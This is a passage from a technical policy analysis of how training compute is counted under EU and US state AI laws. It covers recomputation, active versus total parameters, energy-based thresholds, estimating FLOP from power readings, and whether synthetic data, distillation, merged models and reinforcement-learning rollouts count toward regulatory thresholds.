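Developers can also choose how much computation to repeat. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) describes a selective method, developed at Nvidia, that repeats only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. This added 2.7 per cent to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6 per cent for a model with 530 billion parameters. In the example above, adding 2.7 per cent would bring the executed total to 9.2 × 10^24, still below the threshold. A count of executed operations would therefore depend on how much computation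 the developer chose to repeat to save memory.

Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish MFU from hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts repeated operations. On 2,240 A100s, the 530-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 42.1 per cent with full recomputation. The chips executed about a third more operations than this implies, or roughly 56 per cent of their peak. A provider who used 56 per cent as U would unintentionally include the recomputation. Selective recomputation and a better division of work between the GPUs raised MFU to 54.2 per cent. Someone who assumed the same utilisation for both versions would conclude that the slower one had used 29 per cent more compute.

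The guidelines do not mention the padding that some mixture-of-experts programs add. Multiplying this padding does not contribute to the model either, so the reason for excluding recomputation seems to apply to it too. The architecture-based formula leaves out both padding and recomputation, while a count of the operations the chips executed includes them.

### Total and active parameters

The largest error among these examples comes from the choice of P. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

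| Value of P | 6PD |
|---|---|
| 671 billion (total) | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 37 billion (active) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The results differ by a factor of 18, and the EU threshold lies between them. The active figure is the right one because the 6 in the formula counts the operations that involve each parameter for each token. An expert that does not receive a token does no arithmetic for it in either the forward or the backward pass. Training changes nearly all the parameters over the whole run because different tokens go to different experts, but each token still requires arithmetic for only 37 billion of them.

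The hardware rules out the higher figure. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in the formats used for training. Even at their full 8-bit speed, these chips would have taken about 170 days to perform 6 × 10^25 operations, and at a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, more than a year. The lower figure would have taken less than a month at 40 per cent. Checking one method against the other can expose an error of this size, even when the hardware estimate is rough.

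The guidelines require developers of mixture-of-experts models to use the general formula and count the operations in a full pass, which involve only the active parameters. The guidelines do define P as the total number of parameters, but only in the short formula for dense models. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both recommend counting only active parameters.

The same split appears with a newer open-weight model, Reflection AI's Beam. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training compute is therefore 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP if all parameters are counted and 3.3 × 10^24 if only the active ones are. Reflection AI then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, each would have had to average about 2.6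 × 10^14 useful operations per second to raise the lower figure to 10^25. The pre-training figure alone therefore does not show whether Beam is above or below the 10^25 threshold.

Software can introduce this error automatically. If a model's description omits the active parameter count, the tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses the total instead. For DeepSeek-V3 this would inflate MFU 18-fold, so any true value above about 5.5 per cent would be reported as an impossible value above 100 per cent. For a model with a smaller ratio of total to active parameters, the wrong result could look plausible.

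### Why not count what the chips actually do?

For its 2022 guide, Epoch AI tried to measure training compute directly, without either formula, by using profilers, which are programs that record what other software does while it runs. None of the profilers it tried, including Nvidia's and PyTorch's, reliably measured a full training step. They left out some operations and overcounted others, mostly in the backward pass.

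Profilers also differ in what they count as one operation. GPUs usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Nvidia's speed figures and the 6PD formula count this as two operations, but some profilers count it as one. Such a profiler would report a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP as 8 × 10^24.

Even a perfect profiler's count would depend on the software. Erben and colleagues note that compilers, driver settings and the chip's instruction set can affect the number of operations executed. The chip could sometimes execute fewer operations than the formula implies. For example, Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two matrices by splitting each into four blocks and doing seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight, plus some extra additions. One round of this would reduce the total for the 10,000 by 10,000 matrices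 in the C++ and NumPy test from 2 × 10^12 operations to about 1.75 × 10^12. A second round, inside each block, would reduce it to about 1.53 × 10^12.

Using one round of Strassen's method for all the matrix multiplication in a training run would reduce a nominal 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 9.6 × 10^24 executed operations. Developers rarely do this, because the method increases rounding errors and GPUs have circuits designed for ordinary matrix multiplication. The guidelines refer to operations "performed", so a provider could argue that the lower number is correct. But 6PD would still give the nominal figure, and the model would be no less capable.

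BitNet is an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit, which replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6PD could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. They divided 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet's arithmetic reduces energy use. This weights operations by energy, which conflicts with the principle that all operations count equally. If one addition replaces a multiplication and an addition, a count that treats all operations equally falls by no more than about half. If those additions use integers, the EU might not count them at all.

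### How well the two methods agree

When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models for its 2022 guide, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. Erben and colleagues cite this work as showing a maximum gap of about a factor of two. They also compared the methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This spread suggests that some of the 23 pairs differed by more than a factor of two.

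Llama 3.1 405B shows where much of the gap comes from. Meta's 30.84 million hours of H100 time would amount to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the total would be 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25. The two architecture-based figures, 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25, correspond to utilisation of 35 and 37 per cent. The uncertainty in utilisation is therefore much larger than the difference between the short formula and the detailed count. The whole range lies between the European and Californian thresholds, so the uncertainty makes no legal difference for this model.

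Closer to a threshold, the Commission's 30 per cent margin can cover a typical disagreement between methods. The margin is 30 per cent of the estimate, so if the true figure for a run is 10^25 FLOP, any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 is within it. The highest of these is 1.86 times the lowest, so two methods that differ by the average factor of 1.4 can both satisfy the rule, but if they differ by a factor of two, at least one must be outside the margin.

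Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, this is 9.95 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. If the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, the average gap, the mean would differ from each by a factor of about 1.18. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and providers may still use just one method.

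## What would 10^25 FLOP be in energy, and would an energy threshold work better?

Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of chip energy on Nvidia H100s at a typical utilisation. The same run would take about 17 GWh on the older V100 and about 3 GWh on the newer B200. A fixed energy threshold would therefore exempt larger training runs as chips improved, and if two developers trained the same model on different chips, only one might exceed the threshold. This fault is serious in a law about dangerous capabilities but less so in one about electricity use.

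### Converting operations into energy

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. Dividing the operation count, C, by this speed gives the chip time in seconds, and multiplying the time by the chip's power gives the energy in joules:

E = C × power / (peak speed × utilisation).

The number of chips does not appear in the formula, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time. For an H100 with a rated power of 700 watts, at 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is

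10^25 × 700 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.77 × 10^13 joules.

One GWh is a million kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so the run uses about 4.9 GWh. The table repeats the calculation for four generations of Nvidia GPU, using 16-bit speeds and counting only the chips' energy. The last column shows how many operations a developer could perform with 5 GWh.

| GPU | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Operations for 5 GWh |
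|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 300 W | 16.7 GWh | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A100 | 312 | 400 W | 8.9 GWh | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| H100 | 989 | 700 W | 4.9 GWh | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 3.1 GWh | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The speeds of the V100 and A100 come from Nvidia (2020), and the V100's power comes from *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG. For the two newer chips, the table uses half the speeds Nvidia advertises, because those assume that half the parameters are zero. For example, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, and using that number in the formula would give half the correct energy.

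The B200's 1,000 watts is the rating for the version in eight-GPU servers. In a comparison of its chip generations, Nvidia lists a maximum of 1,200 watts for the B200's generation and a speed about 11 per cent higher than the one in the table. With those figures, 10^25 FLOP would take 3.3 GWh.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 21.6 GWh for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, going by the GPU-hours and rated power in Meta's model card. That is 5.7 GWh per 10^25 FLOP, higher than the 4.9 GWh in the table because the run's implied utilisation was about 35 per cent, while the table assumes 40.

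### What utilisation does to power

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. On H100s, 10^25 FLOP would take 9.8 GWh at 20 per cent utilisation and 3.3 GWh at 60 per cent, if the chips drew 700 watts in both cases. But a chip that does less arithmetic per second usually draws less power, so the true range is probably narrower.

Enskat and Wiesner measured how power changes with MFU on single GPUs. Their A100 drew an average of 189 watts at an MFU of 0.4 per cent and 307 watts at 28 per cent, both well below its rated 400. A straight line through these two averages gives about 273 watts at 20 per cent and, if extended slightly beyond the data, 358 watts at 40 per cent. At those power levels, 10^25 FLOP would take 12.2 GWh at 20 per cent MFU and 8.0 GWh at 40 per cent. Doubling MFU would therefore save about a third of the energy, compared with half under the constant-power formula.

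This correction is rough. The averages combine several models and number formats, and Enskat and Wiesner switched off the fused attention kernels that developers normally use. The measurements also come from a single GPU, which never has to wait for others. On a cluster, a GPU stalled in a communication kernel can draw nearly full power while doing no useful arithmetic.

### Number formats and the newest chips

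Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, shows little or no improvement in 16-bit efficiency. Nvidia lists a 16-bit peak of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, but the rated power is less certain. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported from unofficial sources that Nvidia had raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take 3.1 GWh at the lower rating and 4.0 GWh at the higher one, compared with 3.1 GWh on a B200.

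Rubin's gains are in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The next table gives the energy for 10^25 FLOP in each format, again at 40 per cent of peak speed and using the higher power rating for Rubin.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4.9 GWh | 2.5 GWh | Not supported |
| B200 | 3.1 GWh | 1.5 GWh | 0.8 GWh |
| Rubin | 4.0 GWh | 0.9 GWh | 0.5 GWh |

Real savings would be smaller because developers who train in 8-bit formats keep some steps in 16 bits. Chips also spend more time waiting for data from memory when their arithmetic is faster, which makes 40 per cent of the higher peak hard to reach. Even so, the number format can change the energy used several-fold, but not the operation count, because the European Commission counts all floating-point operations equally.

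Nvidia also publishes figures for a whole data centre, so the same conversion can include cooling and other equipment. A 100-megawatt site would hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 43 hours and use 4.3 GWh. In an 8-bit format, the same number of operations would take about ten hours and 1.0 GWh.

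The site has 2,500 watts available per GPU. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 8 per cent of the power would remain for the CPUs, networking and cooling, so the GPUs probably run below their maximum power. A formula that uses rated power would then overstate their energy use.

### How a 5 GWh threshold would work

Suppose a law replaced the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with one of 5 GWh of chip energy, which is about what H100s would use for that much computation. Two developers then train the same model, which needs 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The one with A100s uses 11.6 GWh and has to comply, while the one with B200s uses 4.0 GWh and does not. Under the current rule, both are above the threshold.

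Differences in software would have a similar effect. On H100s at constant power, 5 GWh is enough for 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. A developer with well-tuned kernels could therefore use two thirds more compute to train a model before reaching the threshold. Lowering the clock speed would also allow more compute under the threshold, since in one test on A100s it cut GPU energy by 22 per cent without changing the arithmetic. An energy threshold is therefore not independent of implementation.

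A fixed energy threshold would also allow more compute over time. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled roughly every two years. If efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, the energy now needed for 10^25 FLOP would be enough for 5.4 × 10^25 in five years. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by about 29 per cent a year to keep it at the same amount of compute. They could not set a schedule for this in advance with much confidence, because progress is uneven. At 16 bits, the B200 needs 37 per cent less energy than the H100 for the same work, while Rubin appears to need no less than the B200.

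Some drift might be welcome, because a regulator who wanted to cover just the few largest runs would have to revise an energy threshold less often than a FLOP threshold. The EU's 10^25 figure has attracted complaints that it is outdated, because more models exceed it every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power required to train frontier models was doubling annually as of 2025, faster than efficiency was improving. If training runs stay the same length and utilisation does not change, the energy of the largest run doubles each year and its compute grows 2.8-fold. If the largest run only just met both thresholds one year, the largest run three years later would use 22 times the FLOP threshold but only 8 times the energy threshold.

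However, chip design would set the pace of this adjustment. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is no less capable if a newer chip trains it with less electricity. If the Commission wants to raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, it can amend the FLOP figure directly.

Lawmakers could remove most of the hardware effect by setting a different energy threshold for each chip and number format, such as 8.9 GWh for A100s and 4.9 GWh for H100s. But those figures come from dividing 10^25 operations by each chip's efficiency, so the law would be an indirect limit on operations that still depends on an assumed utilisation.

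### The case for energy

Energy has advantages as a regulatory measure. The joule has an internationally agreed definition, and an electricity meter can record energy use without access to the model or its code. Power companies already meter large sites for billing, so an outsider with no stake in the model holds at least one record of the site's electricity use. A developer cannot lower a meter reading by choosing a different value for P, leaving out attention or counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

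Units of energy are hard to redefine, but it is easier to change which equipment's energy use is counted. A law would therefore need to specify what to count and how to divide a building's electricity between jobs.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter mainly because it correlates with capabilities and risks, it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Energy is at least as easy to quantify and may be easier for an outsider to verify, but it is harder to estimate early. Before a run, a developer can calculate operations from the planned model and dataset sizes, whereas an energy forecast also needs the chip type, number format, utilisation and actual power draw. Energy also correlates less closely with capability, because the same amount of energy allows different amounts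 of training in different years.

Even under a law that regulates compute, a meter reading can still set a rough upper limit on the operation count. At full utilisation and rated power, H100s would need almost 2.0 GWh to perform 10^25 FLOP in a 16-bit format. Lower clock speeds might reduce this by a fifth or so, to about 1.5 GWh. If a developer's chips used only 1 GWh for a 16-bit run, the run almost certainly stayed below the EU threshold, whatever the software. The same reading would not show that an 8-bit run stayed below it, because 10^25 FLOP would take about half as much energy in that format.

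### When should efficiency count?

If a rule is meant to find models with dangerous capabilities, it should not reward energy efficiency. Newer chips and better kernels reduce the electricity needed to train a model without reducing the risk from using it. An energy threshold would also first benefit companies that can afford the latest hardware. A university or small company with older GPUs would reach the threshold with a smaller model, even though thresholds are meant partly to spare such developers.

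If a law aims to reduce electricity use, an energy threshold works better than a FLOP threshold. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal and technical analysis, connects the continued growth of models to growing energy and resource consumption. A developer who trains a model with 4 GWh instead of 11.6 GWh has used less electricity, so lighter duties make sense, but a FLOP threshold would treat the two runs alike.

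Even then, a threshold for individual training runs would address only part of the problem. Ten runs of 4 GWh each would all stay below a 5 GWh threshold while using 40 GWh between them. The threshold would also miss the electricity used to run the finished model. A charge on each kilowatt-hour, or a reporting duty for all of a company's AI work, would fit the aim better because a developer could not avoid it by splitting its work into smaller runs.

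Energy is also an incomplete measure of environmental harm. *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a policy brief that followed a workshop at the École normale supérieure in Paris in December 2025, recommends that regulators use other environmental indicators alongside energy consumption. One GWh from a coal plant causes far more emissions than one from a wind farm, and a data centre's demand for cooling water matters more in a dry region. A threshold in GWh also doesn't distinguish between uses of computing. The brief says further regulation will need objectives, which raises the difficult question of what people use computing for.

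If the concern is local electricity supply, a limit in megawatts is more useful than one in GWh, because the grid operator has to meet the load at each moment. A training run that uses 5 GWh draws an average of 6.9 megawatts if it takes 30 days and 42 megawatts if it takes five. The Energy Efficiency Directive's 500-kilowatt threshold for data centres is closer to this kind of limit, because it depends on installed power.

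### Estimating operations from power

Regulators could also keep the FLOP threshold and use power readings to estimate the FLOP count. In 2026 a researcher tested this with two V100 GPUs, assuming that an inspector could see a computer's power draw but not its training code. The researcher trained small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, which varied in features such as width, number of layers and length of text, and recorded each one ten times. A PyTorch tool provided the correct count for comparison by adding up the operations implied by the sizes of the matrices.

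The simplest estimator was a linear model that used power alone. It took the energy above the idle level, subtracted a fixed overhead for the length of the run, and divided the rest by the energy per operation:

C = (energy above idle − overhead power × time) / energy per operation.

The researcher fitted the two constants, overhead power and energy per operation, on two thirds of the configurations and tested the model on the remaining third. Across 200 random splits, the median error was 12.9 per cent. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised the linear model's median error to 15.1 per cent. A small neural network that used all these signals and the running time had a median error of 10.4 per cent.

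These median errors are smaller than many of the differences between architecture-based and hardware-based estimates, and they fit within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. But half the errors were larger than the median, and the first linear model was off by more than 20 per cent on many configurations. The error also rose when the researcher ran workloads designed to mislead the estimator.

Calibration explains much of the accuracy. All 88 configurations used the same two GPUs and the same 16-bit format, so one value for energy per operation could work for all of them. The researcher also kept only configurations in which the GPUs were active at least 80 per cent of the time, which excluded jobs with long waits, where the chips would have used more energy per useful operation.

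An inspector who estimates FLOP from energy use would need to know which chips and number formats the developer used, and to have tested that combination beforehand. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. For example, suppose an H100 run performed 10^25 FLOP using 4.9 GWh. At the V100's rate in the conversion table, 16.7 GWh for 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would estimate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the H100s had performed the same 10^25 FLOP in an 8-bit format, using 2.5 GWh, the estimate would fall to 1.5 × 10^24.

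Enskat and Wiesner's results on power prediction show how specific the calibration has to be. Each additional percentage point of MFU raised power by 4.49 watts on the A100 but by only 1.21 watts on an AMD MI210. With one straight line for each GPU, their predictions were off by about 10 per cent on average. Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size reduced the average error to about 1 per cent, but they tested those lines on the same data used to fit them.

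They were predicting power from arithmetic. Inferring arithmetic from power is harder, because a GPU draws much of its power regardless of how much arithmetic it does. At an MFU of 28 per cent, the A100 drew 307 watts. A 5 per cent error in that reading, about 15 watts, corresponds to 3.6 percentage points of MFU, or 13 per cent of the operations. On Nvidia's L4, a GPU designed mainly for running finished models, MFU rose from 0.5 to 22 per cent while average power rose only from 63 to 70 watts. An error of a few watts on that chip could hide most of that rise in MFU.

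## Which parts of a model's development count as training?

Which parts of development are counted can change a model's compute total far more than the training software does. Full recomputation, a software choice, increases the operations the chips execute by up to a third. Including the compute a developer used to generate training text, or to train models it merged into the final one, can make the total several times larger.

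A developer may use one model to write training text for another, train separate models to score answers, merge several models into one, and abandon versions that perform poorly. The EU guidelines cover most of these activities, but US state laws do not mention many of them.

### Narrow and wide counts

The European Commission defines training compute differently for each of its two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. The Commission based this wider rule on recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act that mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

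Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small model and 5 × 10^22 to generate its training data. The total is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the lower threshold applies only to the compute used for training itself, so the model stays below it.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, proposed counting a computation as training if it updates the final model's parameters or uses the model's current state to create inputs for those updates. They would exclude work that could serve equally well to train other models.

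US state laws are much shorter on this point. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counts a model's first training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". California's definition is almost identical, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Illinois law also counts the original run and material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster.

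| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public and so may look like any other public data | Does not count, because other models can reuse it | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
| Discarded samples | Count, because the developer needed them to select the rest | Do not count, for the same reason as other synthetic data | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
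| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Not named, but the general rule appears to include them | Count, because they depend on the model's current state | Not addressed | Reinforcement learning counts; rollouts not named |
| Reward models | Training them does not count; no specific reason given | Running them can count; training them counts only if they learn together with the main model | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
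| Distillation | Training the teacher does not count; no specific reason given | Running the teacher counts if its output is specific to the student | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
| Merged or reused weights | Count, because their training is part of the new model | Merged: shared work counts once. Reused: only the largest component counts, because combining models may add little capability | All count if the developer trains the combined model further | Modifications to an earlier model count; merging not named |
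| Abandoned experiments | Do not count if only people learn from them | Do not count, because they advance the field in general | Do not count, because the final model does not explicitly contain their information | Not mentioned |

The state definitions specify what the total "shall include", so a regulator or court could still count activities that the definitions don't mention.

### Generated data and discarded samples

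If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the generation of all 100. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. For each token the developer keeps and trains on once, the cost is therefore

2Gk + 6P,

where G is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the data, P is the number in the model being trained, and k is the number of tokens generated for each one kept. If the two models are the same size and the developer keeps one token in ten, the cost is 26P. Under Erben and colleagues' rule it is 6P, less than a quarter as much.

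Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best trillion.

| What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Training only | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training and generation of the kept tokens | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training and generation of all tokens | 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP |

The discarded text alone moves the model above the EU threshold. The developer could apparently bring the total back to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the dataset, because the guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data. But competitors could then use the data too.

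Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data because a developer can store it, sell it or use it for another model, as it can with text written by people. They also want to treat a company that generates data itself the same as one that buys it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission would have found it hard to adopt this exclusion.

### Teachers and reward models

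In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but the compute used to generate its outputs still appears to count as synthetic data generation, unless the data is public.

For example, suppose a teacher model has 400 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating 1 trillion tokens with it takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes another 2 × 10^24. The student's total under the EU rules is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 2.03 × 10^26, more than 70 times as much.

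*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls this the "distillation loophole". Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute spent on R1. The paper credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training.

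New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed that rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Under the amended act, the company in the example is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But the act requires a transparency report only before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the student does not qualify as one. If a different company with no large models of its own had trained the student on the teacher's outputs, the act would not cover that company at all.

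The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training, but do not mention the compute used to run them. Running a reward model helps to improve the main model, so that compute probably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a frozen scoring model when its output is specific to the model being trained. They would also count the compute used to train a scoring model if the two models learn from each other.

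The exclusions for teachers and reward models apply "whether or not" the teacher or reward model is the model being assessed. Read literally, this could exempt a model's own pre-training if the model later served as its own teacher. The Commission presumably did not intend that, because the guidelines also require providers to count all compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

### Ten models in one

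Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses their weights to build one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up the compute for all ten gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25. Each total equals a legal threshold, and the laws apply only above these thresholds, so a little more training could take the model over.

Erben and colleagues chose the largest component because combining models may use their existing abilities without creating new ones. They acknowledged that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence of this, and suggested that regulators switch to summing the components if it became common.

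Unlike the largest-component rule, the European Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train any weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point, so the ten models would apparently count as 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would also add up their compute if the developer trained the combined model further. If the ten stayed separate and a program sent each question to one of them, the Forum would treat them as ten models of 10^25 FLOP each.

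The sum can count the same work more than once if the models have a common ancestor. Suppose all ten began as copies of a base model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then received 10^24 FLOP of specialised training. Adding the ten totals gives 10^26, but the developer actually used

9 × 10^24 + 10 × 10^24 = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would count the base model's training compute only once when models built on it are merged. The guidelines do not state this, but if ten such models were merged, counting that compute ten times would include operations that nobody performed.

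### Reinforcement learning

A model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning are called rollouts. Generating them can take more compute than updating the parameters.

Neither the EU guidelines nor the state laws mention rollouts. In the EU, they appear to count under both the general rule on capabilities and the rule on private synthetic data, which also covers discarded samples. The New York and California laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, and rollouts are an essential part of it.

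Erben and colleagues explicitly count rollouts as part of training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

They argue that AlphaGo Zero's games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them, which distinguishes these rollouts from reusable synthetic data. The distinction is less clear for language models. A developer can save a model's successful solutions to math problems and use them to train another model. The same text could then count as a rollout for the first model but as exempt synthetic data for the second.

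#### Does 6PD still work?

The short formula, 6PD, covers only the tokens used for parameter updates. If D is the number of those tokens and R is the number the model generates, the total is

C ≈ 2PR + 6PD.

Generation takes more compute than the updates once the model generates more than three tokens for each one it trains on.

| Tokens generated per token trained on | Total per token trained on | Share captured by 6PD |
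|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8P | 75% |
| 4 | 14P | 43% |
| 10 | 26P | 23% |

Scoring the rollouts with a reward model of the same size would add another 2PR if the model reads every generated token. Using each rollout for several updates increases D, which makes generation a smaller share of the total.

The guidelines' general formula does not solve the problem. The text multiplies the operations in a "full pass" (a forward and a backward pass) by the number of full passes, whereas the equation multiplies them by the number of forward passes. The two numbers are equal in ordinary training, but generation uses only forward passes. If a model generates ten tokens for each token it trains on, the text gives 6P operations per trained token and the equation gives 66P, while the correct figure is 26P. A provider should therefore calculate the operations used for generation separately.

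Hardware records include both generation and updates but may not show how much compute each used. The two can also use different number formats on the same GPU, such as 8-bit for generation and 16-bit for updates. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format and accept that this may overestimate the total.

#### How large is its share?

Post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. They cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. They note that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had published detailed information about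 its training.

The share may have been much higher for Reflection AI's Beam. If all its GPUs ran throughout the four weeks of reinforcement learning, this stage would have matched the compute of pre-training with each GPU averaging only 1.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 13 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak. Leaving out rollouts for such a model could remove a large part of the total compute.

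### Rules to close the gaps

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for deciding what counts and how developers should report it.

| Ambiguity | Proposed principle |
|---|---|
| Does work outside the final training run count? | Count everything the developer spends on the project before the final system is ready |
| What about public models and data? | Leave out the compute behind free, openly available resources |
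| Does safety work count? | Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not improve capabilities |
| What if exact figures are unavailable? | Accept reasonable estimates |
| How can a regulator check the choices? | Require an itemised report that justifies estimates and exclusions |
| What if a developer shifts spending to avoid the measure? | Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which can trigger duties |
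| What if training methods change? | Update thresholds and counting rules regularly |

The first principle would also count the compute used for teacher models and abandoned experiments. If a developer spent 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a final run and 6 × 10^24 on versions it discarded, its total under the EU rules could be 8 × 10^24, but Casper and colleagues would count 1.4 × 10^25.

They would also count recomputation and multiplications by zero, because the hardware performs them. Counting these operations makes it harder to hide work, but it also makes the total depend on the software again. A regulator could avoid that by counting teacher models and discarded versions but leaving out recomputation.

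The exemption for open resources creates a loophole, because a developer could publish a partly trained model and then continue training it without counting the earlier training. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. The same condition could apply to the EU exemption for public synthetic data.

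Developers can choose between machine-generated data, which takes more compute, and human-written data, which costs more money. Separate compute and cost thresholds, where exceeding either one is enough, would address this choice. New York's original law required a model to exceed both, so a model that stayed below either one avoided the main definition. A cost threshold would also need regular revision. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million and note that computing gets cheaper every year.

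*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes adjustments for particular techniques. It deals mainly with the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

**Fine-tuning.** They would count it only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, including when the developer splits it into several rounds. They define a detectable improvement as a 2 per cent fall in the model's prediction error. Under a published scaling law, this requires multiplying compute by

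0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. The rule creates a new sharp threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could receive another 1.3 × 10^25 and still count as 9 × 10^25, while another 1.4 × 10^25 would take its total to 1.04 × 10^26. California's law avoids this by counting fine-tuning of any size.

To account for distillation and other reuse, regulators could cover every student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold. Alternatively, they could lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, because reuse can save up to 90 per cent of the compute. However, the savings vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, which would justify lowering the threshold by a factor of only 2.5.

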